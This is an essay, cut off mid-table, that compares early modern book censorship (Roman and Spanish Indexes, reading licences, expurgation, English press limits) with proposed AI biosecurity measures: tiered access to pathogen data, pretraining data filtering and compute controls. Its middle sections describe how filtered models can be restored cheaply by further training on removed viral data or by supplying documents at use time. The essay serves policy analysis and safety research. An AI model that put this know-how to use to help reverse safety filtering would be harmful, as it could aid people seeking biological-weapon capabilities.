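The Church never meant to keep forbidden books from everyone, and its officials could grant a named person a reading licence to keep and read them. Educated Italians were relying on these licences before the Roman Index existed. In October 1558 Ippolito Salviani, the pope's physician, wrote to a friend that nobody would be able to read Gessner's new book on fish without permission from the inquisitors, but added, "I know that they will give me a license."

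Doctors with fewer connections had more trouble. Professors at Bologna sent Rome long lists of the medical books they wanted to keep, and their own ambassador thought they were asking for too much. The Master of the Sacred Palace refused to license the whole university and told each doctor to apply for the books most necessary to his profession. Salviani's friend, the naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi, seems to have lost some of his library to the fire in 1559. He later obtained several licences. An inquisitor wrote one of them into Aldrovandi's copy of an encyclopaedia in 1603, allowing him to read it at one particular villa. In 1595 another professor, Girolamo Mercuriale, needed permission to take his books from Bologna to a new post in Pisa.

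In time the licences became routine. Marcus has studied nearly 6,000 requests from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, about a tenth of them from physicians. She and McMahon counted at least 521 requests over about twenty years for banned books on the Council of Trent alone. The applicants included monks, lawyers, priests, at least twenty-nine bishops and a still-life painter, who also wanted Fuchs's book on plants. Officials approved almost all the bishops' requests, but they were much stricter about Sarpi's history and about Machiavelli, whose *Prince* they rarely licensed. In 1633 Barbosa applied for a long list of banned books, including his own and Sarpi's, and somebody crossed out Sarpi's.

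Social standing mattered as much as need in getting a licence to read banned books. Martin (2021), reviewing *Forbidden Knowledge*, notes that licences went largely to the powerful and to professionals on good terms with the Church. Many other owners kept their banned books and said nothing.

The licences also changed what a ban meant. When the cardinals of the Index learned in 1621 that another committee had banned every printed commentary on the Council, they doubted they could enforce the ban, because it covered so many important works. They decided to license anyone who applied to the Master of the Sacred Palace. Demand rose at once, and about 60 per cent of the dated requests for these books come from 1621 to 1624. Readers also began asking permission to use handwritten collections of the same material, which had circulated for decades without anyone applying for a licence.

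Officials had little control over a book once they had licensed a reader. Federico Borromeo, the archbishop of Milan, obtained banned works for the library he had founded, on condition that they did not come into other people's hands. The bishop of Imola asked for a licence that also covered his deputy. In 1636 another bishop, Maurizio Centini, asked to quote Barbosa and use Barbosa's material in his own writing. The next year he published a theological work that did so, and readers with no licence could then find some of Barbosa's material there.

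By 1670 the physician Francesco Redi could joke in a letter to Leopoldo de' Medici that forbidden books would cost him his soul. He had a licence from the Inquisition to read many of them. Marcus finds that by then banned medical books were openly shelved in public libraries and sold second-hand. If the Church wanted Fuchs's work to disappear, it failed completely, but it did rather better at the smaller aim of restricting such books to educated men whom officials knew by name.

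### Grading virus data by risk

The modern proposal to restrict data starts from the observation that a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. Developers who left certain virus data out of the training data for two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, found that the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. After a 2025 meeting to mark fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up safety rules for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) made the case for such controls in *Science*.

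*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to how much the data would probably help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | Kind of data, in general terms | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
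| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Nothing, though the provider may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who used the data and why, and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on how animal viruses behave, including how they cross between species | Proof of identity and a physical security key; the data carry hidden marks so that officials can trace a leak |
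| BDL-3 | Data on what makes human viruses harmful | Approval for the particular use, and work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening in advance, and the strictest version of the secure environment |

In a secure research environment, the data stay on the host's computers. Researchers submit code, the host runs it, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. For virus data, the host would also check the results for dangerous sequences or instructions, and would not release the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous material. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing examples do not involve large-scale AI training, which might need its own computing clusters.

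A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting any, preferably with a simple tool from the Board, and a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as universities with government grants. They would apply only to newly created data, so nobody would try to withdraw existing datasets.

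During an outbreak, policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about the virus, because fast sharing helps people develop tests and vaccines. The proposal does not specify who would decide that an outbreak was serious enough, or how quickly. The exemption also could not really be temporary, since data that thousands of laboratories have downloaded will stay public after the outbreak ends.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the tiers hypotheses that need testing. They acknowledge that hidden marks in data may not survive editing, that monitoring can flag innocent users, and that nobody has found a way to keep data hidden while researchers work with them. Their largest assumption is that the most dangerous abilities require functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus does, and not just its genetic sequence. They point out that several models already predict some properties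 of viruses from sequences alone, and say the framework will need revision if models can learn enough that way.

### Would the tiers repeat the Index's mistakes?

The tiers would avoid the worst mistake of 1559 because officials would judge data by their content, not by who produced them. Data as harmless as Gessner's book on fish should not end up restricted. BDL-1 is the worrying exception, because it would make people who study viruses of crops or farm animals keep records and accept download limits, although most of them work on nothing that could start a human pandemic.

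The timing would also be better, because scientists would have to classify data before they existed, which makes the scheme more like licensing before publication than like the Index. But rules for new data would not cover the millions of virus sequences already in public archives. Some of the same researchers have shown that further training on the sequences left out of Evo 2 restores part of the missing ability. If sequences matter most, the rules would come about as late as Paul IV's Index did. If functional data matter more, there is still time, because laboratories have to produce those data one experiment at a time, with money and skill that few groups have. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post on a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The case for BDL-3 and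 BDL-4 therefore looks much stronger than the case for BDL-1, which mostly covers kinds of data that anyone can already download.

Readers of the published tiers would still learn which kinds of data experts fear. If the data themselves are locked up, that is much less useful than learning the title of a banned book on sale in Frankfurt. It becomes more useful if another country leaves the same kind of data open, much as Protestant printers kept banned books available. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, and write that the framework can work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

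Controlled access would also improve on the reading licence. An Italian doctor took the banned book home, whereas a scientist working in a secure environment never has a copy of the data to lend, lose or sell. Centini's kind of leak is harder to stop, because a model trained on restricted data can reveal some of what it learned to people who never had permission, and staff cannot tell by inspecting the model whether it can. Keeping the weights inside the secure environment is a sensible precaution for the most hazardous data, but it makes training a model there less useful to legitimate researchers.

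Restricted access to data would also face the pressure that weakened the Index. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, already uses committees to control access to human genetic data for the sake of privacy. Applicants can wait months, and some complain that the decisions are arbitrary. Barbosa spent at least five years lobbying cardinals and a pope about his book, so a deadline and a right of appeal would be an improvement. But a committee with a deadline and many requests may start approving nearly everything, as the cardinals did in 1621. Secure environments are also expensive, which would favour large, well-connected institutions unless governments pay for access. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared environment for small laboratories.

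The plan was still a proposal in March 2026, when Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed it on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write a first version of the rules if Congress is slow. Past NIH rules of this kind have applied only to institutions that take its money, so a company that paid for its own virus experiments could ignore them.

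## Cutting passages and filtering training data

The Index banned books that were useful to Catholic doctors, sometimes because of a few sentences and sometimes only because of the author's religion. The Church made these books available to them again mainly through expurgation, which meant cutting out the offending passages. AI developers want training-data filtering to do something similar, by producing a model that can explain how a vaccine works but cannot help anyone make a weapon.

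### Who marked the passages

The Index of 1564 included rules for books that were mainly good and useful but contained dangerous passages. Catholics could not read these books until the proper authorities had corrected them, according to Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* (2019). Someone had to go through each book and write out the corrections, and until then the book was in effect banned.

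The Spanish Inquisition cut passages from books as well as banning books outright. The University of Notre Dame's *Introduction to Inquisition Censorship documents* recounts that it assigned the cutting to the scholar Benito Arias Montano, whose first list of cuts appeared in 1571. The Inquisition issued a new Index of banned books in 1583 and a companion volume of cuts in 1584. The companion was more than twice as long, presumably because the cuts to a single book can fill pages, while a ban takes one line.

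The instructions left very little for the person making the cuts to decide. Bridwell Library's *Expurgations for a Bible* describes a Spanish list from 1667 with entries for the notes in a Bible printed at Salamanca. The compilers ordered that note 20 on Psalm 16 be cut from a particular phrase onwards and that note 22 be cut entirely.

Compilers also kept finding more to object to in the same books. Amatus Lusitanus, a Portuguese physician of Jewish descent who openly doubted priestly celibacy, had published a collection of seven hundred medical cases. In 1581 the Portuguese Inquisition demanded four cuts to his work, and by 1624 it wanted about a hundred (Baudry, 2020, *A Survey on Inquisitorial Microcensorship of Books in Portugal*).

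The Spanish Index grew from 72 pages in 1559 to more than 1,000 in 1632. Historians at the University of Notre Dame doubt that inquisitors often leafed through anything so large when they inspected bookshops and ships' cargoes, and it was always missing new books. Some surviving copies have additions in inquisitors' handwriting, so at least a few tried to keep theirs current. Protestants also made use of the lists. In 1601 a publisher in Saumur reprinted the 1584 volume of passages to be cut, with an essay pointing out how harmless some of them were.

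Rome took longer. Clement VIII's Index of 1596 came with instructions on who could expurgate a book and what he should cross out, and bishops and inquisitors were supposed to publish their corrections, but hardly any did. For medical books, officials hoped to use the professors at Padua, which had one of the best medical faculties in Europe. Davies (2021), in *Review of Forbidden knowledge*, describes poor coordination between Rome and the regions and a largely futile committee made up mostly of laymen. The faculty "had better things to do", according to Times Higher Education's *Forbidden Knowledge, by Hannah Marcus*, and the only professor who took an active part was its most heterodox. Davies names one volunteer, the philosopher Cesare Cremonini, who seems to have joined to please the authorities. His service helped him when they later investigated his own opinions.

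The Master of the Sacred Palace published Rome's only volume of cuts in 1607. It never became legally binding, but officials usually made the cuts a condition of a reading licence. The volume left out much of the work done for it, including many corrections by Girolamo Rossi, a physician in Ravenna, which never left the archive. Rossi was an unusually dedicated expurgator. Davies mentions that bored or tired censors frequently gave up.

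### What surviving copies show

Publishing a cut did not remove text from copies people already owned. The best-documented case is Copernicus's *De revolutionibus*, which argued in 1543 that the earth goes round the sun. The Inquisition did not want to ban it outright, because astronomers might need its observations to adjust the calendar. In 1616 Rome suspended the book until it was corrected, and in 1620 it announced ten changes that presented the earth's motion as a hypothesis. Rome spelled out its corrections for very few books, according to the University of Rochester. The university's own copy of *De revolutionibus* has two Protestants' names pasted over on the title page and is missing a whole treatise.

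Owners had to make the ten changes themselves. Owen Gingerich, an astronomer at Harvard, spent three decades tracking down 601 copies from the first two printings. He found that owners had corrected about 60 per cent of the copies that were in Italy at the time of the decree and virtually none of those elsewhere, according to a 2002 press release on SpaceNews. A rare exception is a copy in Poznań that belonged to a Jesuit college. Somebody made every change in it and wrote on the title page that the book was now permitted. Galileo crossed out the offending words in his copy with a line so thin that he could still read them, according to an article from PCPS-CE.

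Copies of other books show the same range. Some censors cut passages out with a blade or covered them in thick ink. Others drew thin lines, or inserted blank slips on which a later owner could write the missing words back in. Baudry has examined more than 600 copies in Portugal, and found evidence of censorship in 49 of 82 copies of Amatus, again about 60 per cent. He sees expurgation as office work done from a list, and some of the mistakes look like those of people following a routine. He disagrees with historians who treat expurgation as a failure or as the work of bad-tempered individuals.

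Printers could remove forbidden passages more thoroughly than book owners could. Baudry found fourteen copies of a Spanish work of philosophy, published under the name of Oliva Sabuco, in the Portuguese collections searched. Nine come from a 1622 Portuguese edition that left out the forbidden passages, and censors had marked four of the other five. A Portuguese reader would probably never have seen the full text.

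Neither figure of 60 per cent measures how many readers missed the forbidden passages, since the owner of a corrected Copernicus might have read them before correcting them. Censors did not always aim to keep readers ignorant, either. Davies reports Marcus's view that crossing out a heretic's name served to mark who belonged to the Catholic community and was never meant to make readers forget the name. One censor, working from the Spanish Index of 1612, struck out only the word "useful" from a medical bibliography's entry on the Protestant botanist Leonhart Fuchs.

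### Building a filter

A developer who filters training data makes the cuts before any copy of the model exists, so no one who owns a copy has to cooperate. The most fully described filter is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The researchers wanted a language model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

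The filtering started with a blocklist, a list of suspicious terms. An existing AI model drew the terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, and software then searched the whole training collection for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 91.6 per cent of the main collection, passed without further inspection. Searching for words is crude, but it takes very little computing and leaves far fewer documents to inspect closely.

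A classifier can then score the documents in that pile, and software discards those above the developer's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents, including examples that experts had labelled as either worrying or ordinary biology. The complete filter took about a day and a half to run on 80 high-end chips. The classifier needed less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

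O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtering without the classifier. They removed every document in the main collection that contained two or more blocked terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the total. For a smaller final stage of training, which had more scientific text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 per cent of the documents. Adding the classifier as a second check reduced this to 4.96 per cent, so it cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had caught.

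A filter can mistakenly let dangerous text through or remove harmless text. Engineers measure the first error with recall, the share of dangerous text that the filter catches, and the second with precision, the share of removed text that is dangerous. With a lower threshold, the filter removes more of both kinds of text, which improves recall and usually reduces precision.

When dangerous text is rare, even an accurate classifier can remove far more harmless documents than dangerous ones. Suppose 100,000 documents in a collection of a billion are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would remove 99,000 dangerous documents and almost 10 million harmless ones, a precision below 1 per cent, and it would still miss 1,000 dangerous ones. The harmless documents removed are only about 1 per cent of the collection, but they will mostly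 be ones that resemble the target, such as papers on public health and vaccines.

### Removing words instead of documents

Software that discards whole documents can remove a long, useful article because of one paragraph. Keeping the article is also risky, because models can learn from short fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English documents in 2019, still picked up some basic French from stray phrases in them.

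They therefore compared document-level filtering with token-level filtering, which removes only the offending tokens and keeps the rest of the document. Their models were too small to know anything really dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted the model to keep its knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They tried two ways of removing a medical token. In the first, the token remains in the passage the model processes, but the training software never adjusts the weights to predict it. This is a little like Galileo's thin line, because the words stay legible and the model may learn something from them. The second replaces the token with a blank placeholder, which is closer to thick ink.

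To compare the errors, Rathi and Radford varied the threshold so that their filters removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million weights at each setting. When removing tokens and removing documents weakened the models equally in medicine, removing tokens weakened them less in biology.

Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do as badly at medicine as each filtered model. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the compute to match the token-filtered version, and about one-thirtieth to match the document-filtered version. The filtered models did little better than guessing on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. On common health questions, the token-filtered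 model's answers scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model's.

They found that a less careful labeller can do almost as well if the developer lowers the threshold for removing text, accepts losing more good text, and has enough compute to make up for it. The need for extra compute favours large companies.

Results at the scale of a commercial developer are less dramatic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered weapons-related text out of pretraining data and trained models from scratch. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they report that this cut the models' advantage over random guessing by 33 per cent on a test of harmful knowledge and preserved their useful abilities.

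### Filtering a protein model

Biological models are a harder test for filtering, because their developers usually publish the weights. Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, relied on filtering to prevent misuse.

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including several members of the UK AI Security Institute, published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study of what such a filter achieves. They worked with ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, by predicting amino acids that the training software has hidden. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full data and on versions with different amounts of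 viral data removed. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

The models' predictions were measured by their loss, which rises as their guesses get worse. At 650 million parameters, the strictest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, which means the model typically gave the right answer about 15 per cent less probability. On other proteins, the loss moved by no more than 0.008 in either direction at any model size, changing that probability by less than 1 per cent. By this narrow measure, the filter did almost no harm to legitimate users.

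The filtered models also improved less on viral proteins as they got larger. The team tested how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, using a correlation in which 1 would be a perfect match with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, both groups improved by practically the same amount. Filtering even made the largest models slightly better at predicting which parts of a folded non-viral protein touch.

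These results make the filter look slightly more effective than it was. One family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the damage to the largest model's viral predictions, and for several other families the team found almost no loss on the mutation test. Filtering more widely also brought diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing about 42 times as many entries increased the damage to viral prediction by a factor of only 1.6. The team trained each model only once because of the cost. They also stopped training well before the usual point, while the effect was still growing, so a fully trained model might show a larger one.

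### The price of putting the knowledge back

Filtering an open-weight model's training data is worthwhile only if the effect is hard to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues measured how much further training on the missing viral data the filtered models needed to match the unfiltered ones. The 3-billion-parameter model needed the most computation, between 14 and 24 exaFLOP, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations.

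A single chip can do this much computation in less than a day. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training, can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second. The team assumed that training software would achieve 34 per cent of this, or about 1.2 exaFLOP an hour. At that rate, 14 exaFLOP takes about 12 hours on one chip and 24 exaFLOP about 20 hours. They also assumed that an hour on an H100 costs $4, which gives a total of $47 to $79 using unrounded figures.

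The original training run used about 315 billion tokens, and recovery needed at most 1.4 billion, less than half of 1 per cent. At the same prices, the whole training run would have cost about $19,000. The filter left non-viral performance almost unchanged, so it had little effect on legitimate users, but anyone who wanted to undo it could do so cheaply. Recovery did slightly worsen performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the team found that it raised the loss on them by 0.011 to 0.026, more than the filter itself had but far less than the gap that recovery closed on viral proteins.

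Recovery does cost more for larger models. By the same arithmetic, it cost between $1 and $1.50 at 150 million parameters and about $14 or $15 at 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But if it grew in proportion to size beyond their biggest model, restoring one a hundred times larger would still cost less than $10,000, which many people who might want to do it could afford. That estimate may be too low, because the cost grew faster than model size at the smaller sizes.

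Filtered language models resist for longer, though the extra cost to an attacker may be small. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. That is more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards they tried, and most such safeguards fail within a few hundred steps. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that the same attack would cost roughly $50 today.

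In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, tried to increase the amount of training a model needs to relearn filtered material. They again used medicine as the unwanted subject, and began by removing the most medical fifth of the training text. Every fifty steps during pretraining, they used some of the removed documents for one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

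The table below gives results for the largest models tested, which had about a billion parameters. Its middle columns give the increase in loss on exam questions compared with an unfiltered model, so a good method has high numbers for medicine and low numbers for everything else.

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Medical tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
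| Removing tokens | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then "unlearning" after training | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made recovery take about twenty times as much effort, but only three times as much in the smallest models, so it too seems to work better in larger ones. It was also more selective than the alternatives, though all four methods hurt performance on biology. On these questions, the token filter lowered performance on medicine by roughly three points for each point on biology, which is no better than the document filter. This result doesn't support Rathi and Radford's case for filtering tokens, although Glarou and Jaggi chose their settings to match general performance, which is a different comparison.

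Even with twenty times as many tokens, the attack is small compared with pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens in this case, and 2.09 million is about a ten-thousandth of that. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model on medical papers, which may well happen before it can answer difficult questions. When they continued the attack past that point, the suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, but ended level with the model whose medical tokens had been removed.

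### Material that arrives after training

A filter controls what a model learns in training but not what it reads later. A user can paste a document into the conversation, and a model with a search tool can fetch one. The model then works from that text, using the general skills of reading, summarising and reasoning that the developer did not want to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues found in tests that their filtered models could use dangerous information when somebody supplied it. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal handling of harmful text, helped to prevent this. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied it with documents.

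This weakness probably matters more each year, as models get better at research. A filtered model that can search the web may catch up with unfiltered models by reading fifty papers in a few minutes. The early Catholic censors had a related problem, since a doctor whose copy of Fuchs had been censored could read a friend's uncensored copy.

Exploiting either weakness requires the removed material, or something like it, to train the model on or to give it while it works. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding such data out of their $79 figure, arguing that most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Undoing a filter on knowledge held in only a few laboratories would cost an attacker much more. Maiwald and colleagues therefore conclude that filtering may need controls on access to the models or to the data, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

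One of their findings supports that idea. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the model mostly got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. It did not easily generalize from the families it had seen to the missing ones. Restricting data on particular viruses could therefore affect models, though mainly for those viruses. In a further experiment, however, training the filtered model on laboratory results for permitted, non-viral proteins recovered a good part of its lost ability to predict viral mutations. An unfiltered model still gained more from the same training and stayed ahead.

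Filtering dangerous documents out of a billion others also gathers them into one collection, which then needs guarding. A developer who published that collection would make the filter easier to reverse, much as the compilers at Antwerp and Madrid gave Protestants a guide to the passages Rome disliked. Maiwald and colleagues decided not to release the data they had withheld from training, their model weights or the code for the recovery experiments.

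Defenders of filtering accept much of this but reply that the alternatives are worse, at least for open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's post on its own study, argues that most other safeguards are plausible only where the developer runs the model and can monitor its users. Once people have downloaded a model, filtering its training data beforehand is one of the few protections left. O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as one layer among several for the same reason.

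They can also point out that a price in dollars understates the difficulty. Restoring a language model requires a suitable collection of text, and some of the people a developer worries about would not know how to train a model at all. This reply is fair for novices but much weaker for a capable group, and it does not help if somebody skilled does the work once and publishes the result.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data. Some critics had expected the opposite, because they thought a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject could not recognise a question it ought to refuse.

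### Volume and judgement

Software removes the tedium that defeated the committee at Padua. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens and needed a day and a half to filter the data. The filtering also didn't depend on people far away obeying, as the censorship of Copernicus had, because every copy of the finished model came from the same filtered data.

Filtering still requires judgement, but the people who prepare the examples now exercise it. A classifier copies the distinctions in its training labels, so somebody must first decide what counts as dangerous. Drawing such distinctions is difficult even in medicine. Rathi and Radford counted anatomy, virology and medical genetics as medicine in one of their tests, but a biologist might reasonably classify all three as biology. With weapons, it is much harder to separate papers that help defend against a disease from those that help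 spread it, and the experts who could do so have other work. The Church also struggled to get experts' time. A labeller with different aims could just as easily apply the same method to politics or religion.

Knowledge is also harder to cut out of a model than a sentence is out of a book. Once a censor had inked over note 22, a reader could not recover its exact words from the rest of the Bible. A model builds an ability from thousands of partial sources, and the filter's designers can only guess which of them mattered. Researchers therefore have to train whole models to find out what a filter did, so their results come from models far smaller than those in commercial use. Maiwald and colleagues add that nobody has yet connected their measures of prediction to the ability to cause harm. A fall of 0.124 in a correlation might therefore remove a real danger or make no difference.

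Mistakes are harder to see as well. A reader of an expurgated Amatus could tell from the black ink that a passage was missing, and might be able to read it if it was only thinly crossed out. A reader of the 1622 Sabuco had no such warning, because the printer had closed up the gaps. A filtered model is closer to that edition, since its user sees no mark where the missing knowledge would have been. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered model ordinary health questions, it still produced answers, most of them wrong.

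## Limits on presses and limits on computing power

Anyone with a filtered model and the missing data can use a rented chip to restore the removed knowledge, so a government worried about that knowledge might prefer to control the chips. English governments had a similar idea about printing presses, since counting presses took less work than reading manuscripts to judge them. In the preamble to its 1662 law (British History Online, *Charles II, 1662*), Parliament declared that "no surer meanes can be advised" against seditious books than reducing the number of presses.

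### Few towns, few printers and four founders

The Star Chamber's order of 1586 confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge. In May 1615 the Stationers' Company limited the City of London to nineteen presses, according to British History Online, which describes most such attempts as ineffective.

The decree of 1637 named twenty master printers and controlled the size of their businesses. Under the text in Rushworth, a master could keep two presses, or three if he had served as Master or Upper Warden of the Company. He could train between one and three apprentices, depending on his rank. This kept the trade from training many more printers than the law would allow to set up shop, but it did nothing about the journeymen, who had finished their training and had no business of their own. The Star Chamber blamed much secret printing on unemployed journeymen, so it ordered every master to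 employ at least one who was offered to him, even if he and his apprentices could do the work without him.

Presses also needed type, and the decree allowed only four founders to cast it. Those four supplied every lawful printing house in London, which made them a narrower chokepoint than the printers. The Star Chamber also required the joiners and smiths who made presses to tell the Company who the customer was before starting work.

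Existing masters stood to gain from these rules. The historian Cyprian Blagden, quoted in Primary Sources on Copyright, had no doubt that the Stationers promoted the decree for their own benefit. The government approved it because the Stationers promised better protection against dangerous books.

### What Parliament kept in 1662

Historians disagree about how much of this survived in the Licensing Act. The text of the Act shows that Parliament kept most of the rules on letter-founders, though Deazley writes that it abandoned them. Section X allows "but four Master Founders of Letters for printing" and has the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London choose them. Section XII limits founders' apprentices, and section XIII makes founders employ journeymen who need work. Unlike the earlier rules, the Act does not name the four founders. It also replaces their limit of two apprentices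 with the printers' scale of one to three, and drops a clause that let each founder employ one untrained boy to break the waste metal off new type.

The tenth of the Commons' complaints of 1695 fits this reading, because it was that the Act limited the number of both printers and founders. *The stationers and the printing acts* (Treadwell, 2002) also fits, since it agrees with another historian that Parliament took the Act largely from the 1637 rules.

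Deazley is more convincing about the penalties. People who set up a press without notifying the Company could go to prison under the decree but owed five pounds under the Act. Half the fine went to whoever sued them, which gave neighbours and competitors a reason to inform. The Act also dropped the pillory and the whipping through London. But a printer or founder convicted under it still lost his trade for three years, and for life after a second offence, and judges could add prison or corporal punishment.

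Parliament made two larger changes. It let York keep a press, provided the archbishop licensed its books of divinity and it printed no Bibles or works the London Stationers owned. It also let all existing master printers stay in business, but barred new ones until deaths and departures reduced the number to twenty.

### Counting the printing houses

The number was far above the limit. The best collection of figures is in Henry Plomer's 1900 history of English printing, available from Project Gutenberg. Child's work on the decline of the Stationers' Company gives estimates for the same years.

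| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1615 | 19 presses allowed in the City of London | British History Online |
| 1637 | 20 master printers allowed, besides the king's and the universities' | Rushworth |
| 1649–50 | 60 printers who gave bonds, a few of them outside London | Project Gutenberg |
| 1660 | 60 or 70 master printers | Child |
| 1663 | 60 printers in London, by Roger L'Estrange's count | Project Gutenberg |
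| 1668 | 35 master printers | Child |
| July 1668 | 32 working printing houses on an official list | Project Gutenberg |

L'Estrange wanted to cut the number of printers from sixty to twenty at once. He expected this to put many men out of work, and proposed to support them with fines on booksellers who had sold seditious books. He also admitted it would be hard to find twenty printers who were qualified, able to run a business and trustworthy.

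Officials drew up the list of July 1668 six years after the Act. It has 24 ordinary businesses, run by twenty masters and four printers' widows, where the Act aimed at twenty. It also has four offices with special rights, which belonged to the king's printers and to John Streater, whom Parliament had exempted by name. Four more printers had set up since the Act and "contrary to it". The number of lawful ordinary businesses was close to the Act's target mainly because of two disasters. L'Estrange reported in October 1665 that eighty printers, evidently including workmen, had died of the plague. The Great Fire of 1666 then put eight masters out of business, and without it there would have been 32 lawful ordinary businesses.

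Five days later officials surveyed the presses. Their figures add up to 65 presses in 26 houses, not counting two small proof presses. The Act allowed twenty master printers, each of whom could keep at least two presses. *Cum privilegio* (Nipps, 2014) instead gives twenty as the number of presses the government wanted and says London had perhaps triple that, which roughly matches the count of 65. Without the four privileged offices, the total is 47 presses in 22 houses. Seven of those houses had more than two presses, which was lawful only for former heads of the Company or with a bishop's permission. James Flesher, the largest employer, had five. Thomas Leach had one workman and one press, which he did not own.

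The Act was therefore better at keeping new printers out than at reducing the number already there, at least among the printers officials knew about. Enforcement against newcomers was still weak. According to the survey, three of the four illegal printers were to be indicted at the next court session. Plomer could not find out whether they were, but one of them, John Darby, worked for many more years and printed Andrew Marvell's *Rehearsal Transpros'd*, a satire that annoyed the government.

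Plomer concludes that printers openly ignored the Act and set up new presses every year. But he wrongly believed that it had lapsed between 1665 and 1685, and his own evidence suggests that the limit on towns worked much better than the limit on printers. He finds hardly any presses outside the permitted towns between 1662 and 1695: one in the Newcastle area, whose owner soon moved to York, and one in Exeter in 1688. Bristol got a press in 1695, the year the Act ended, and Plymouth and Shrewsbury each got one in 1696. A stranger printing books in a small town was probably easier to notice than one more printer in London, though printers also had a reason to stay in London, since the main customers and booksellers were there.

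### The smith's complaint

By 1695 the Commons thought these rules fell mostly on people who had done nothing wrong. Their tenth reason for ending the Act, in the journal on British History Online, was that it stopped trained printers and founders from working "even in an innocent and inoffensive Way". Their fourteenth was that a smith could be fined for failing to report ironwork for a press, even if his customer had not told him what the iron was for.

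Printing presses and AI chips are both general-purpose machines. A press could print a prayer book or a libel, and a modern AI chip can train a model to design vaccines, recommend films or help attack a power station. Lawmakers who restrict such machines have to decide how many harmless uses to restrict in the process, and whether suppliers can reasonably know what their customers are doing.

### How to measure a training run

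Governments can measure AI training more precisely than the Stationers could measure printing. The compute a training run uses is:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an H100 chip could in theory do 990 trillion operations a second and would achieve 34 per cent of that in practice (its utilisation). At that rate, 10,000 H100s do about 3.4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and reach 10^25 after 34 days, or about 3 million seconds. At $4 an hour for each chip, the run costs about $33 million. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them today.

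The table sets this beside other figures, with the time that a single H100 would need at the same utilisation.

| Amount of compute | What it corresponds to | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
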